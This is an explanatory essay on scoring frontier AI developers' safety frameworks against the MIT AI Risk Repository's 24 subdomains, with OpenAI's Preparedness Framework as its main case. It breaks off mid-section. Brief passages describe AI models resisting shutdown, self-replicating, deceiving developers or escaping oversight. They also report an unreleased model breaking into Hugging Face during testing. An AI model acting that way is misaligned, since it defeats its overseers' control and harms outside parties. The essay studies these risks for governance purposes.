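# The MIT AI Risk Repository as a measure of which risks frontier AI developers cover

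## What is a frontier safety framework, and what does measuring its risk coverage mean?

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out how a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, will identify, test for and limit severe risks from those models. Twelve companies have published one, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic), Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) and Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind). Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that regulators, auditors and the public now consult these documents to find out what a developer has promised.

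Measuring a framework's risk coverage means checking which risks it addresses at all. The MIT AI Risk Repository ("the repository") is a public database that sorts AI risks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Researchers use the subdomains as a checklist to measure a framework's coverage.

### How a framework works: OpenAI's example

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. An area must meet five criteria to be included. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.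 It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it using only the tools of 2021 without frontier AI. Finally, it must be either immediate or irreversible. A harm that builds up slowly and that people could still correct along the way doesn't meet this last criterion, however large it is.

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for instance by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only the goal. OpenAI tests models against these thresholds during development and before deployment, and tries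 to elicit their full capabilities so that the results do not understate the danger.

Once a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have strong security controls around it, and safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

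OpenAI also lists five Research Categories, which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for tracking. Examples include a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown, or to help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. These categories have no High or Critical thresholds, but OpenAI promises to study them further and sketches a possible response to each.

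OpenAI went through this whole sequence for cybersecurity in 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Two days later it released Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company conceded that these protections would also block some legitimate defensive work.

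This framework may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company builds (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The categories were still in use in mid-November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for the company's next models and was released with them, has a chapter for each of the three Tracked Categories and refers to the same High and Critical levels.

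### Where frameworks came from, and who has one

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, according to its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later.

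Five developers had a framework at the end of 2024, and seven more (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI) published theirs in February 2025, according to the dates in Zhu's archive of framework versions. This fits the International AI Safety Report, which found, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), that the number more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026.

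In late 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six of the remaining eight signatories as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Any study that scores frameworks leaves out companies without one, so its industry average describes only the developers that have published one.

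The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but some laws now require a framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison, lists a duty to write and publish one in California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act, a newly approved Illinois act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some developers have responded with a second document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone scoring either company's framework therefore first has to specify which document and version they mean. Zhu's archive holds nine labelled versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

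Most of the twelve frameworks cover a short and fairly similar list of dangers. When METR compared them in December 2025, the most common were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Many developers widen the biological category to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (together called CBRN). Several also cover loss of control or autonomy, meaning models that replicate themselves, deceive their developers or otherwise escape human oversight. Only a few developers add large-scale manipulation, and two, Cohere and NVIDIA, name unlawful discrimination.

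### What a coverage score is

A coverage score is the fraction of a set of risk categories that a document addresses. To calculate it, a researcher chooses *n* categories and a rule for what counts as addressing one, then reads the document and counts the categories that meet the rule. If *k* of them do, the score is *k/n*.

How many risks a framework covers depends heavily on the rule for counting a risk as covered. For example, a hypothetical framework might be compared with a list of five risks. It sets thresholds and safeguards for biological weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control, it promises a research programme but sets no threshold. It mentions disinformation once, in the introduction, as a serious problem, and it never mentions job losses.

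| Category | What the framework contains | Rule A: a threshold with safeguards | Rule B: any described response | Rule C: any mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold, tests, safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold, tests, safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | A promise of research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation | One sentence of acknowledgement | No | No | Yes |
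| Job losses | Nothing | No | No | No |
| **Coverage score** | | **2/5 = 40%** | **3/5 = 60%** | **4/5 = 80%** |

The score doubles from Rule A to Rule C even though the document is the same. I don't think any of the three rules is wrong.

Rule A suits readers who want to know where a developer has committed to act, and Rule C suits those who only want to know whether the developer has recognised the risk. If someone quotes the percentage without the rule, readers can't tell what it measures.

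Real frameworks raise the same problem. In its comparison, METR counts three threat models for OpenAI, which are the three Tracked Categories. A broader count would add the five Research Categories, for a total of eight. Nuclear weapons are hard to classify because OpenAI names them and describes a response (heightened safeguards, in consultation with the US government) but sets no threshold. They would pass Rules B and C but fail Rule A. Classification can even depend on a single word. When tracking changes between versions, Zhu treated items listed after "including" as part of a commitment's scope and items after "for example" as illustrations only.

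The score also depends on how the list groups risks. If the invented list combined biological weapons and cyberattacks into one category, as the repository does in subdomain 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm), it would have four items, and the same framework's score under Rule A would drop from 40% to 25%. A developer that puts most of its effort into those two dangers would get credit for covering only one category.

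### Coverage, quality and compliance

A framework that gets a tick for cyberattacks may still have weak safeguards against them. In the 2025 version of Meta's framework, the rule was not to release a model at the "high" risk level. In the 2026 version, the rule became "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu codes this change as a weakening, and Meta listed it in its change log. A coverage score would not register the change, because it doesn't affect which risks Meta names. Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced between framework versions weakened or removed a commitment.

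Other researchers have tried to grade the contents more closely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper lists as a limitation that it assesses whether commitments are present and not how good they are, so the scores don't quite measure quality. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a regular grading of AI companies, found that five large developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth": some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

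Compliance, meaning whether a developer does what it wrote, is a separate matter. Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category when one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in 2026. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Whether or not this broke a commitment in the framework, it would not have changed OpenAI's tick for cybersecurity. Checking compliance requires evidence from inside the company. Compliance is now also a legal question in California, where developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

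A missing tick needs to be interpreted with the same care, because a company may be working on a risk that its framework leaves out. OpenAI, for example, notes that its wider safety work deals with many harms that are not severe enough for its framework to cover. A low score is therefore mainly evidence about the framework, and less directly about the company.

### Why the list has to come from outside

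Every framework contains a list of risks, but scoring a developer against its own list would be useless because the score would not account for risks the developer left out. OpenAI tracks three categories and sets thresholds for all three, so it would score 100%, but a developer that tracked only one category could also score 100%.

Pooling the lists of all twelve developers would show where one lags behind the rest, but it would not reveal a risk that all of them had omitted. The lists are also not independent, since OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing Tracked Categories. Developers are not well placed to find the gaps themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as CBRN and cyberattacks, and that most developers score near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified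 yet.

A list like the repository's is useful for measuring coverage because no developer drew it up to fit its own framework. But it may include risks that a company writing about mass-casualty events had no reason to discuss, and it depends on its makers' judgments about what to read and how to divide the categories.

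## How does the MIT AI Risk Repository sort AI risks?

The repository sorts each risk in two ways. Its domain taxonomy groups risks by subject, such as privacy or misinformation, and contains the 24 subdomains that researchers use as a checklist. Its causal taxonomy groups the same risks by who or what causes them, whether they are caused on purpose, and whether they arise before or after an AI system is deployed.

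In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain how they built both. The team, most of whom worked at MIT or the University of Queensland, gathered lists of risks that other people had published, copied out every risk, and looked for a set of categories that would hold them all.

### Finding the source documents

The team followed the Society for Risk Analysis in defining an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, an academic database, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. They looked for English-language documents that combined a term for AI, a term for a classification (such as "taxonomy" or "framework") and one of the words "risk", "harm" and "hazard".

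A document qualified only if its main purpose was to propose a structured classification of AI risks that applied across several places and industries. The team left out documents about a single industry, AI product or category of risk, and those that only repeated someone else's classification. Even a good, detailed study of AI and biological weapons would not qualify, because it deals with only one kind of risk.

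The search and the experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two team members screened them with software that learns from reviewers' decisions and puts the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped when, among other conditions, 50 records in a row were irrelevant, which left 9,343 unread. One of their checks initially failed because the software had placed one of four papers they already knew to be relevant several thousand records down the queue. After they switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two records.

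The team read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. The database search found 21 of these, so the search alone would have missed more than half. Another 13 came from following up references and later citations, and experts, including people whose documents were already on the list, recommended the last 9.

### From 43 lists to one database

Five team members copied each risk into a spreadsheet with its name, its description, supporting quotations and the page number. They kept to the original wording and tried not to guess what the authors had meant. This produced 777 entries.

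Each entry is a category from one source document, so the same risk can appear many times. If ten documents each have a category for privacy, the database gains ten entries. The total number of entries, now over 1,700, measures how much people have written about AI risks, and the number of distinct risks is much smaller.

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers pick the existing classification that best suits their purpose and try to place every item in it. They then study the items that do not fit, revise the categories and try again. This is faster than building categories from nothing, but the final classification still partly reflects the one they started with.

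The domain taxonomy began with a 2022 classification of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six areas and 20 specific risks. Saeri tried to sort 100 entries into it and found no suitable place for many of them, especially those about AI systems failing, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers. The team added a seventh area for safety and failures and several subcategories, bringing the number of subcategories to 24. After a second batch of 100 entries, they reworded categories that applied only to language models and cut the number to 22. Saeri then coded the remaining 577 entries, and the team split one category in two to separate AI systems that act against human wishes from those that merely have dangerous abilities. This produced the 23 subdomains of the first public version.

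Some of these boundaries could easily have been drawn differently. The second draft had a separate category for lethal autonomous weapons. The third draft dropped it, and these weapons now fall under 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm). If the team had kept the separate category, every safety framework that doesn't cover such weapons would have one more gap.

The choice of starting point also makes the list partly dependent on the companies it is used to assess. By April 2025, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) had supplied five of the source documents, more than any other organisation. I don't think this is a serious problem for measuring coverage. Weidinger's taxonomy appeared the year before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, so nobody could have designed the taxonomy to make such a framework look complete.

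### How the repository has grown

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, has released four versions of it, according to its *Repository Update* (2025).

| Version | Date | Source documents | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | about 1,100 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | over 1,700 | 24 |

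The repository added its 24th subdomain, 7.6 (multi-agent risks), in April 2025. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, linked the subdomain to recent research on how AI agents interact. Much of the subdomain's content comes from one 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, and only about 5% of the repository's source documents mention multi-agent risks. A new subdomain can therefore be based on very few documents if they describe something that the existing categories do not cover.

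Version 4 added nine source documents but no new subdomains. One of the nine is a risk management framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which resembles the documents that coverage studies score. Slattery and colleagues expect the database to include more developers' plans over time. If it does, the list will increasingly reflect what developers already choose to write about and be less useful for finding what they leave out.

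The MIT AI Risk Initiative said in *Repository Updates* (2024) that it intended to publish an update every quarter in 2025, but it published only two that year. No newer version seems to have followed. In August 2026 its resource index still listed December 2025 as the latest update, and in November its *About Us* page had no announcement of a newer one. Coverage studies from 2026 therefore use a list that is about a year old.

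### The domain taxonomy

The table below describes all 24 subdomains in plain words. The last column shows the share of source documents that mentioned each one as of April 2025, when the team last published a full breakdown.

| Subdomain | What it covers | Source documents |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Discrimination and toxicity** | | **70%** |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | AI treats or portrays people unfairly because of race, gender or a similar characteristic | 63% |
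| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI exposes users to hateful, violent, illegal or otherwise harmful material | 33% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | AI works less well for some groups, such as speakers of less common languages | 17% |
| **2. Privacy and security** | | **68%** |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | AI leaks sensitive information or correctly infers it | 59% |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Attackers exploit weaknesses in an AI system, its software or its hardware | 37% |
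| **3. Misinformation** | | **46%** |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI spreads falsehoods by accident | 37% |
| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised AI content leaves people without a shared view of the facts | 16% |
| **4. Malicious actors and misuse** | | **71%** |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | People use AI for propaganda, censorship or mass surveillance | 51% |
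| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | People use AI to attack computer systems, or to develop or use weapons | 57% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | People use AI to cheat, blackmail or humiliate others | 40% |
| **5. Human-computer interaction** | | **49%** |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust AI too much or come to depend on it emotionally | 32% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand decisions to AI and lose control, skills or a sense of purpose | 33% |
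| **6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms** | | **76%** |
| 6.1 Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | A few companies or governments gain most of the power and wealth from AI | 41% |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Automation destroys jobs, makes them worse or widens inequality | 41% |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI output displaces creative work or makes culture more uniform | 35% |
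| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Companies or states race to build AI and release unsafe systems | 21% |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Laws and oversight fail to keep pace with AI | 30% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Data centres and hardware consume energy and materials and cause emissions | 38% |
| **7. AI system safety, failures and limitations** | | **75%** |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | AI acts against what its designers or users want, for instance by seeking power | 48% |
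| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | AI has abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design | 25% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | AI fails at its task, especially in unfamiliar conditions | 56% |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | People cannot explain how an AI system reaches its decisions | 33% |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | People mistreat AI systems that may be sentient | 3% |
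| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | AI systems that interact come into conflict, collude or set off chains of failures | 5% |

These numbers come from the paper. On the project's main web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 4.2 is fraud and 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons. Anyone comparing two coverage studies should check which numbering each uses.

The subdomains overlap, as the team acknowledges. For example, AI-generated disinformation could belong under either misinformation or misuse. The coders still put each entry only in the subdomain that seemed most relevant, but someone scoring a safety framework could reasonably count one passage towards two subdomains.

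### The causal taxonomy

The causal taxonomy began as a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which listed eight ways an AI system could become dangerous. The team revised it over three rounds. Coders found Yampolskiy's idea of a "cause" too broad to apply consistently, so they replaced it with the narrower question of whose decision or action leads to the harm. The final version has three variables, each with two main options and a third for risks that are ambiguous or fit neither.

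| Variable | Option | Meaning | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 34% | 39% |
| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 51% | 41% |
| | Other | Something else causes it, or the cause is unclear | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | The harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal | 35% | 34% |
| | Unintentional | The harm is an unexpected result of pursuing a goal | 37% | 35% |
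| | Other | The source document does not make the intent clear | 27% | 31% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before the AI system goes into use | 10% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs once it is in use | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | The time is unclear, or the risk occurs at both stages | 24% | 25% |

The April 2025 figures cover the 1,390 of 1,612 entries that the team could code. The most common combination was a human causing harm on purpose after deployment (18% of entries), followed by an AI system causing harm by accident after deployment (15%).

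These percentages describe how people write about AI risks and are a poor guide to what causes harm. The share of entries that list AI systems as the cause fell by ten percentage points in eight months because the team added new source documents. The coders also followed each document's wording literally. Many people who write about bias ultimately hold the designers responsible, but if a sentence began "the model generates", the coders recorded AI as the cause.

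### Two worked examples

Suppose one source document warns that a user could get a chatbot's help in making a dangerous pathogen, and another warns that an AI agent in public use could disable its off switch in order to finish a task. Under the team's definitions, they would be coded like this:

| | Help with a pathogen | Resisting shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations |
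| Subdomain | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals |
| Entity | Human | AI |
| Intent | Intentional | Intentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |

Small changes in wording can change how an entry is classified. If the first document had warned that models may become capable of designing pathogens, without mentioning a user, the entry would probably go under 7.2 (AI possessing dangerous capabilities), with AI as the entity. Existing entries are split in the same way, with humans as the cause in 76% of those under 4.2 and AI as the cause in 91% of those under 7.2. This matters when scoring safety frameworks. A developer that tests whether its model can help with a biological weapon is dealing with both the capability and the misuse, so one scorer might give it one tick and another might give it two.

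In the second example, the timing depends on who is using the system. The team counts a system as deployed once end users have it, so an agent that resists shutdown while only its developer's staff are using it is a pre-deployment risk. By the same definition, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026 caused harm before deployment, even though the victim was another company. Many source documents give no timing for such behaviour, and about half the entries under 7.1 have "Other" for timing.

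### What a causal profile would add

A causal profile of a safety framework would show which kinds of cause it deals with. To make one, a researcher would list every harmful scenario in the document and code each for entity, intent and timing. Excluding the "Other" options, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations.

Suppose two frameworks both set thresholds for cyberattacks. The first covers only criminals who misuse a released model. The second also covers an unreleased model that attacks its developer's servers, and a released agent that brings down a network by mistake. Both get a tick for 4.2, so their domain scores are the same. But in a causal profile, the first fills one of the eight combinations (human, intentional, post-deployment) and the second fills three.

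Safeguards that stop users from asking for harmful help do little to prevent harm that a model causes on its own, and checks just before release come too late to prevent harm that a model causes during testing. A domain score can't show whether a framework covers either case.

Slattery and colleagues have published a simple causal profile of each source document. Of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version, 59 included post-deployment risks and only 39 included pre-deployment ones. None of the 65 is one of the twelve developers' safety frameworks. The MIT team has also applied the three causal variables to real incidents. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a web tool that displays the group's risks, incidents and governance documents side by side, and describes the causal variables as applying to both the risks and the incidents.

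### The first coverage finding

The first documents scored against the repository were its own sources. The team counted a document as covering a subdomain if they had placed at least one of its risks there. On average, the 43 documents in the first version covered 34% of the 23 subdomains, or just under eight. The broadest, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covered 16, or 70%.

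The April 2025 figures are similar. The median document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains (33%), and the broadest, by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, covered 19 (79%). The updated paper's summary still lists the document by Gabriel's team as the broadest, at 70%, but the detailed results show that it covered 16 subdomains (67%).

Some press coverage mistook this for a finding about companies. FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance* opened by reporting that companies overlook nearly two-thirds of the subdomains on average. It later correctly gave the 34% as an average for "AI risk frameworks", the MIT team's term for the published classifications it had reviewed. Most of these came from universities. By April 2025, only 15 of the 65 had a lead author at a company, and the team noted that the most influential AI developers had contributed little.

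The mistake is understandable, because MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that announced the results, began its press release with organisations' rush to adopt AI. It then said that even the most thorough "framework" overlooked about 30% of the risks, and many readers would take that word to mean a company's policy. The team's own explanation, published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, was clearer. The team worried that people who consult one or two sources may wrongly think they have the full picture.

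At that point, the team only planned to check companies. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, told ITPro in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that his team would use the list "to identify shortcomings in organizational responses". The team later studied what companies say in their own documents, but the 34% figure is unrelated to that work.

The 34% figure needs some care even as a finding about the literature, because several of the documents were never meant to cover every risk. One is a survey of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, so it doesn't cover jobs or the environment. The figure also depends on how finely the list divides the risks. In April 2025 the average document touched on 66% of the seven domains, about twice its coverage of the subdomains, so the literature looks more thorough when measured by domain.

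### What the list can't tell us

The repository records risks that people have written about. It does not estimate how likely each risk is or how much damage it would do, and Slattery and colleagues warn that including a risk does not mean they consider it important. In a separate project, the MIT team has since asked experts to rank the 24 risks.

This is a limitation for coverage scores, because a plain count gives every subdomain the same weight: 1/24 of the total, or about 4 percentage points. A developer loses as much for leaving out 7.5 (AI welfare and rights) as for leaving out 4.2, which includes biological weapons. Weighting each subdomain by how many source documents mention it would not solve the problem. Unfair discrimination would then count 21 times as much as AI welfare simply because more authors have discussed it.

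The list also mixes harms with conditions that make harm more likely. Job losses hurt people directly, whereas weak regulation and opaque models are dangerous mainly because of what they allow. The team acknowledges that the database does not separate the two. A developer can test whether its model helps with cyberattacks, but it is less obvious how to test for 6.5 (governance failure).

The coding also has weaknesses. A single reviewer extracted each entry and a single reviewer categorized it, so nobody measured how often two reviewers would have agreed. The source documents were often vague. Only eight of the 65 explicitly defined risk, and 25 did not describe their methods in any detail.

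The repository includes only risks that already appear in a published classification. The team's search excluded non-English documents and specialist studies of a single risk, and the team accepts that it may have missed risks that were absent from its sources. A framework could therefore cover all 24 subdomains and still leave out a danger that nobody has yet listed.

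## What does scoring OpenAI's framework against the 24 subdomains show?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework prioritises testing for risks in only 3 of the repository's 24 subdomains, according to Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They scored Version 2, which OpenAI published in April 2025. They describe the other 21 subdomains as deprioritised.

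That result depends on the rules used to match OpenAI's text to the repository's categories. One of the three matches is doubtful, and the other two overlap. Under other reasonable rules, the same document scores from 8% to 60%.

### How the study graded the document

Coggins and colleagues asked which risks OpenAI's framework prioritises for evaluation, and how firmly it commits the company to addressing them. An evaluation here means a test of whether a model has a capability that could cause severe harm. To answer the first question, they matched the risks that OpenAI singles out for testing to the repository's subdomains. They chose the repository because it was recent and thorough, and seemed credible to other researchers. It had 97 citations on Google Scholar by September 2025.

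For the second question, they used a scale that Jenny Davis, a sociologist and one of the study's six authors, had developed to describe technology. The scale comes from the theory of affordances, which is about how an object's features affect what people can do with it. Davis and Chouinard set out the scale in *Theorizing Affordances* (2016), partly because researchers tended to treat an object as either affording an action or not.

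Davis wanted to describe how hard an object pushes people towards an action. In an early sketch of the idea on The Society Pages, she compared a wooden fence around a property with a rope. Both keep people out, but the rope relies on their cooperation. On the scale, the fence "demands" that people stay out and the rope "requests" it.

The table below shows the four grades that matter most for OpenAI's framework, from weakest to strongest. The last column gives invented examples.

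| Grade | Meaning | Example in a company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Allows | The object is neutral about the action | The document doesn't mention a test, but staff may run it if they like |
| Encourages | The object makes the action easier or more attractive | Teams that propose a test get extra computing power |
| Requests | The object steers people towards the action, but they can decline | The document says that the company will run a test, but the chief executive can skip it |
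| Demands | People cannot avoid the action | Nobody can release a model until the test is complete |

The scale also has two negative grades, "discourages" and "refuses". Coggins and colleagues treat "demands" and "refuses" as the strongest grades because people can't work around them.

The grade can differ from person to person. In a summary of Davis's book, *How Artifacts Afford*, Kozlowska (2021) explains that a technology may "request" something of one user and "demand" it of another, depending on what each user knows about the technology, how well they can operate it and how much authority they have. In *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Davis told Laddapong (2021) that people could also use the scale to hold companies and governments to account.

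Authority matters especially in a company policy, because staff may have to follow a rule that the chief executive can set aside. The study therefore looked at what the framework means for three groups of decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses), the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

### What the study found

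The study gave six subdomains a grade above "allows".

| Subdomain | Grade | Part of the framework behind the grade |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Requests some evaluation | Tests for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Requests some evaluation | Tests for AI self-improvement, which could outpace OpenAI's oversight |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Requests some evaluation | Tests for AI self-improvement |
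| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Requests some research | A clause about what OpenAI may do if a rival releases a dangerous model |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Requests some research | The study doesn't explain |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Requests some research | The study doesn't explain |
| The other 18 | Allows evaluation | None |

The 18 subdomains in the last row include every subdomain in four of the seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, and human-computer interaction. The rest are 4.1 (disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale), 4.3 (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation), four of the six socioeconomic and environmental subdomains, and 7.4 to 7.6 (opaque models, AI welfare and multi-agent risks).

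OpenAI's three Tracked Categories don't correspond one to one with the three subdomains in which the study found some evaluation. The biological and chemical category and the cybersecurity category both fall under subdomain 4.2, while AI self-improvement counts towards both 6.5 and 7.2.

Even the subdomains with some evaluation are only partly covered. The repository's definition of 4.2 includes lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, and OpenAI has no category for either. OpenAI promises research on nuclear and radiological weapons, but not regular tests. Chemical weapons are also covered less thoroughly than they seem, because OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the combined biological and chemical category.

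OpenAI may still test for a risk graded "allows". Coggins and colleagues point out that the company tested two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, for hallucinations, bias and several other problems that its framework does not prioritise.

### Why no evaluation counts as demanded

Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model "undergoes" a set of automated tests before deployment, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group. Coggins and colleagues grade this as a request, despite the firm wording, because the chief executive appoints the group's members, decides what resources the tests get and can make decisions without the group.

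The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse those decisions. The study classifies this power as another request and casts doubt on whether it is a robust check, because the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". Citing OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, it also says that the chief executive co-leads it. However, Sam Altman had left the committee in September 2024.

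The study gives its strongest grade to one clause in the same PDF. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't hold up a decision by refusing to take part. Coggins and colleagues say this clause "refuses" any attempt by the group to block the leadership. If a PDF can rule out an action by the advisory group, its format can't be the reason it never demands a test.

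The more convincing reason is that the chief executive can enforce rules against the advisory group, which has no way to enforce rules against the chief executive. This imbalance of power fits Davis's idea that the same object can bind some people more tightly than others.

It also means hardly any voluntary framework could earn a "demands" grade, since most companies leave the final decision to their leaders. The grade fairly reflects that these commitments are voluntary, but it is less useful for telling a strict framework from a lax one, because both would probably score zero.

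A law could change the grade of OpenAI's framework even if the text stayed the same. For instance, California's fines for violating a framework give someone outside the company a way to enforce it. The study did not systematically examine how regulation affects OpenAI's framework, and lists this as a limitation.

### The study's other findings about OpenAI

The first version of OpenAI's framework had "low" and "medium" capability levels as well as High and Critical. OpenAI released its o1 model with a medium rating for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. It then dropped the lower two levels from Version 2 because they had made no practical difference to its work.

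From this, Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities for severe harm. "Allows" would be more accurate. OpenAI requires no extra safeguards for models below the High threshold, but the framework offers no reward for releasing them.

The other finding is that the framework allows the chief executive to release models with even more dangerous capabilities. This is easier to support from the text, which makes the leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Neither finding affects the coverage score, since both are about how OpenAI handles risks it already tests for.

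### Who did the scoring, and its limits

The study used two tools that its own authors helped make. Davis developed the grading scale, and Alexander Saeri helped build the repository and did much of the sorting described in the previous section. The paper lists Saeri's affiliation with the MIT group and declares no competing interests.

Saeri's involvement helps, because few people know the 24 definitions as well as he does. But it also means the study can't independently check whether the repository is a suitable list for scoring companies. The paper also doesn't report how many people matched OpenAI's text to the subdomains or how often they agreed.

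The authors state that they analysed only one document from one company. Their result therefore can't show whether OpenAI covers fewer risks than other developers do. It also leaves out some of what OpenAI has published on severe risks, such as the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. The authors also looked at only three groups of decision-makers, all inside OpenAI.

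### Do the six matches hold up?

Two of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories fit subdomain 4.2, so they together count as one covered subdomain, while the repository divides discrimination and toxicity into three subdomains.

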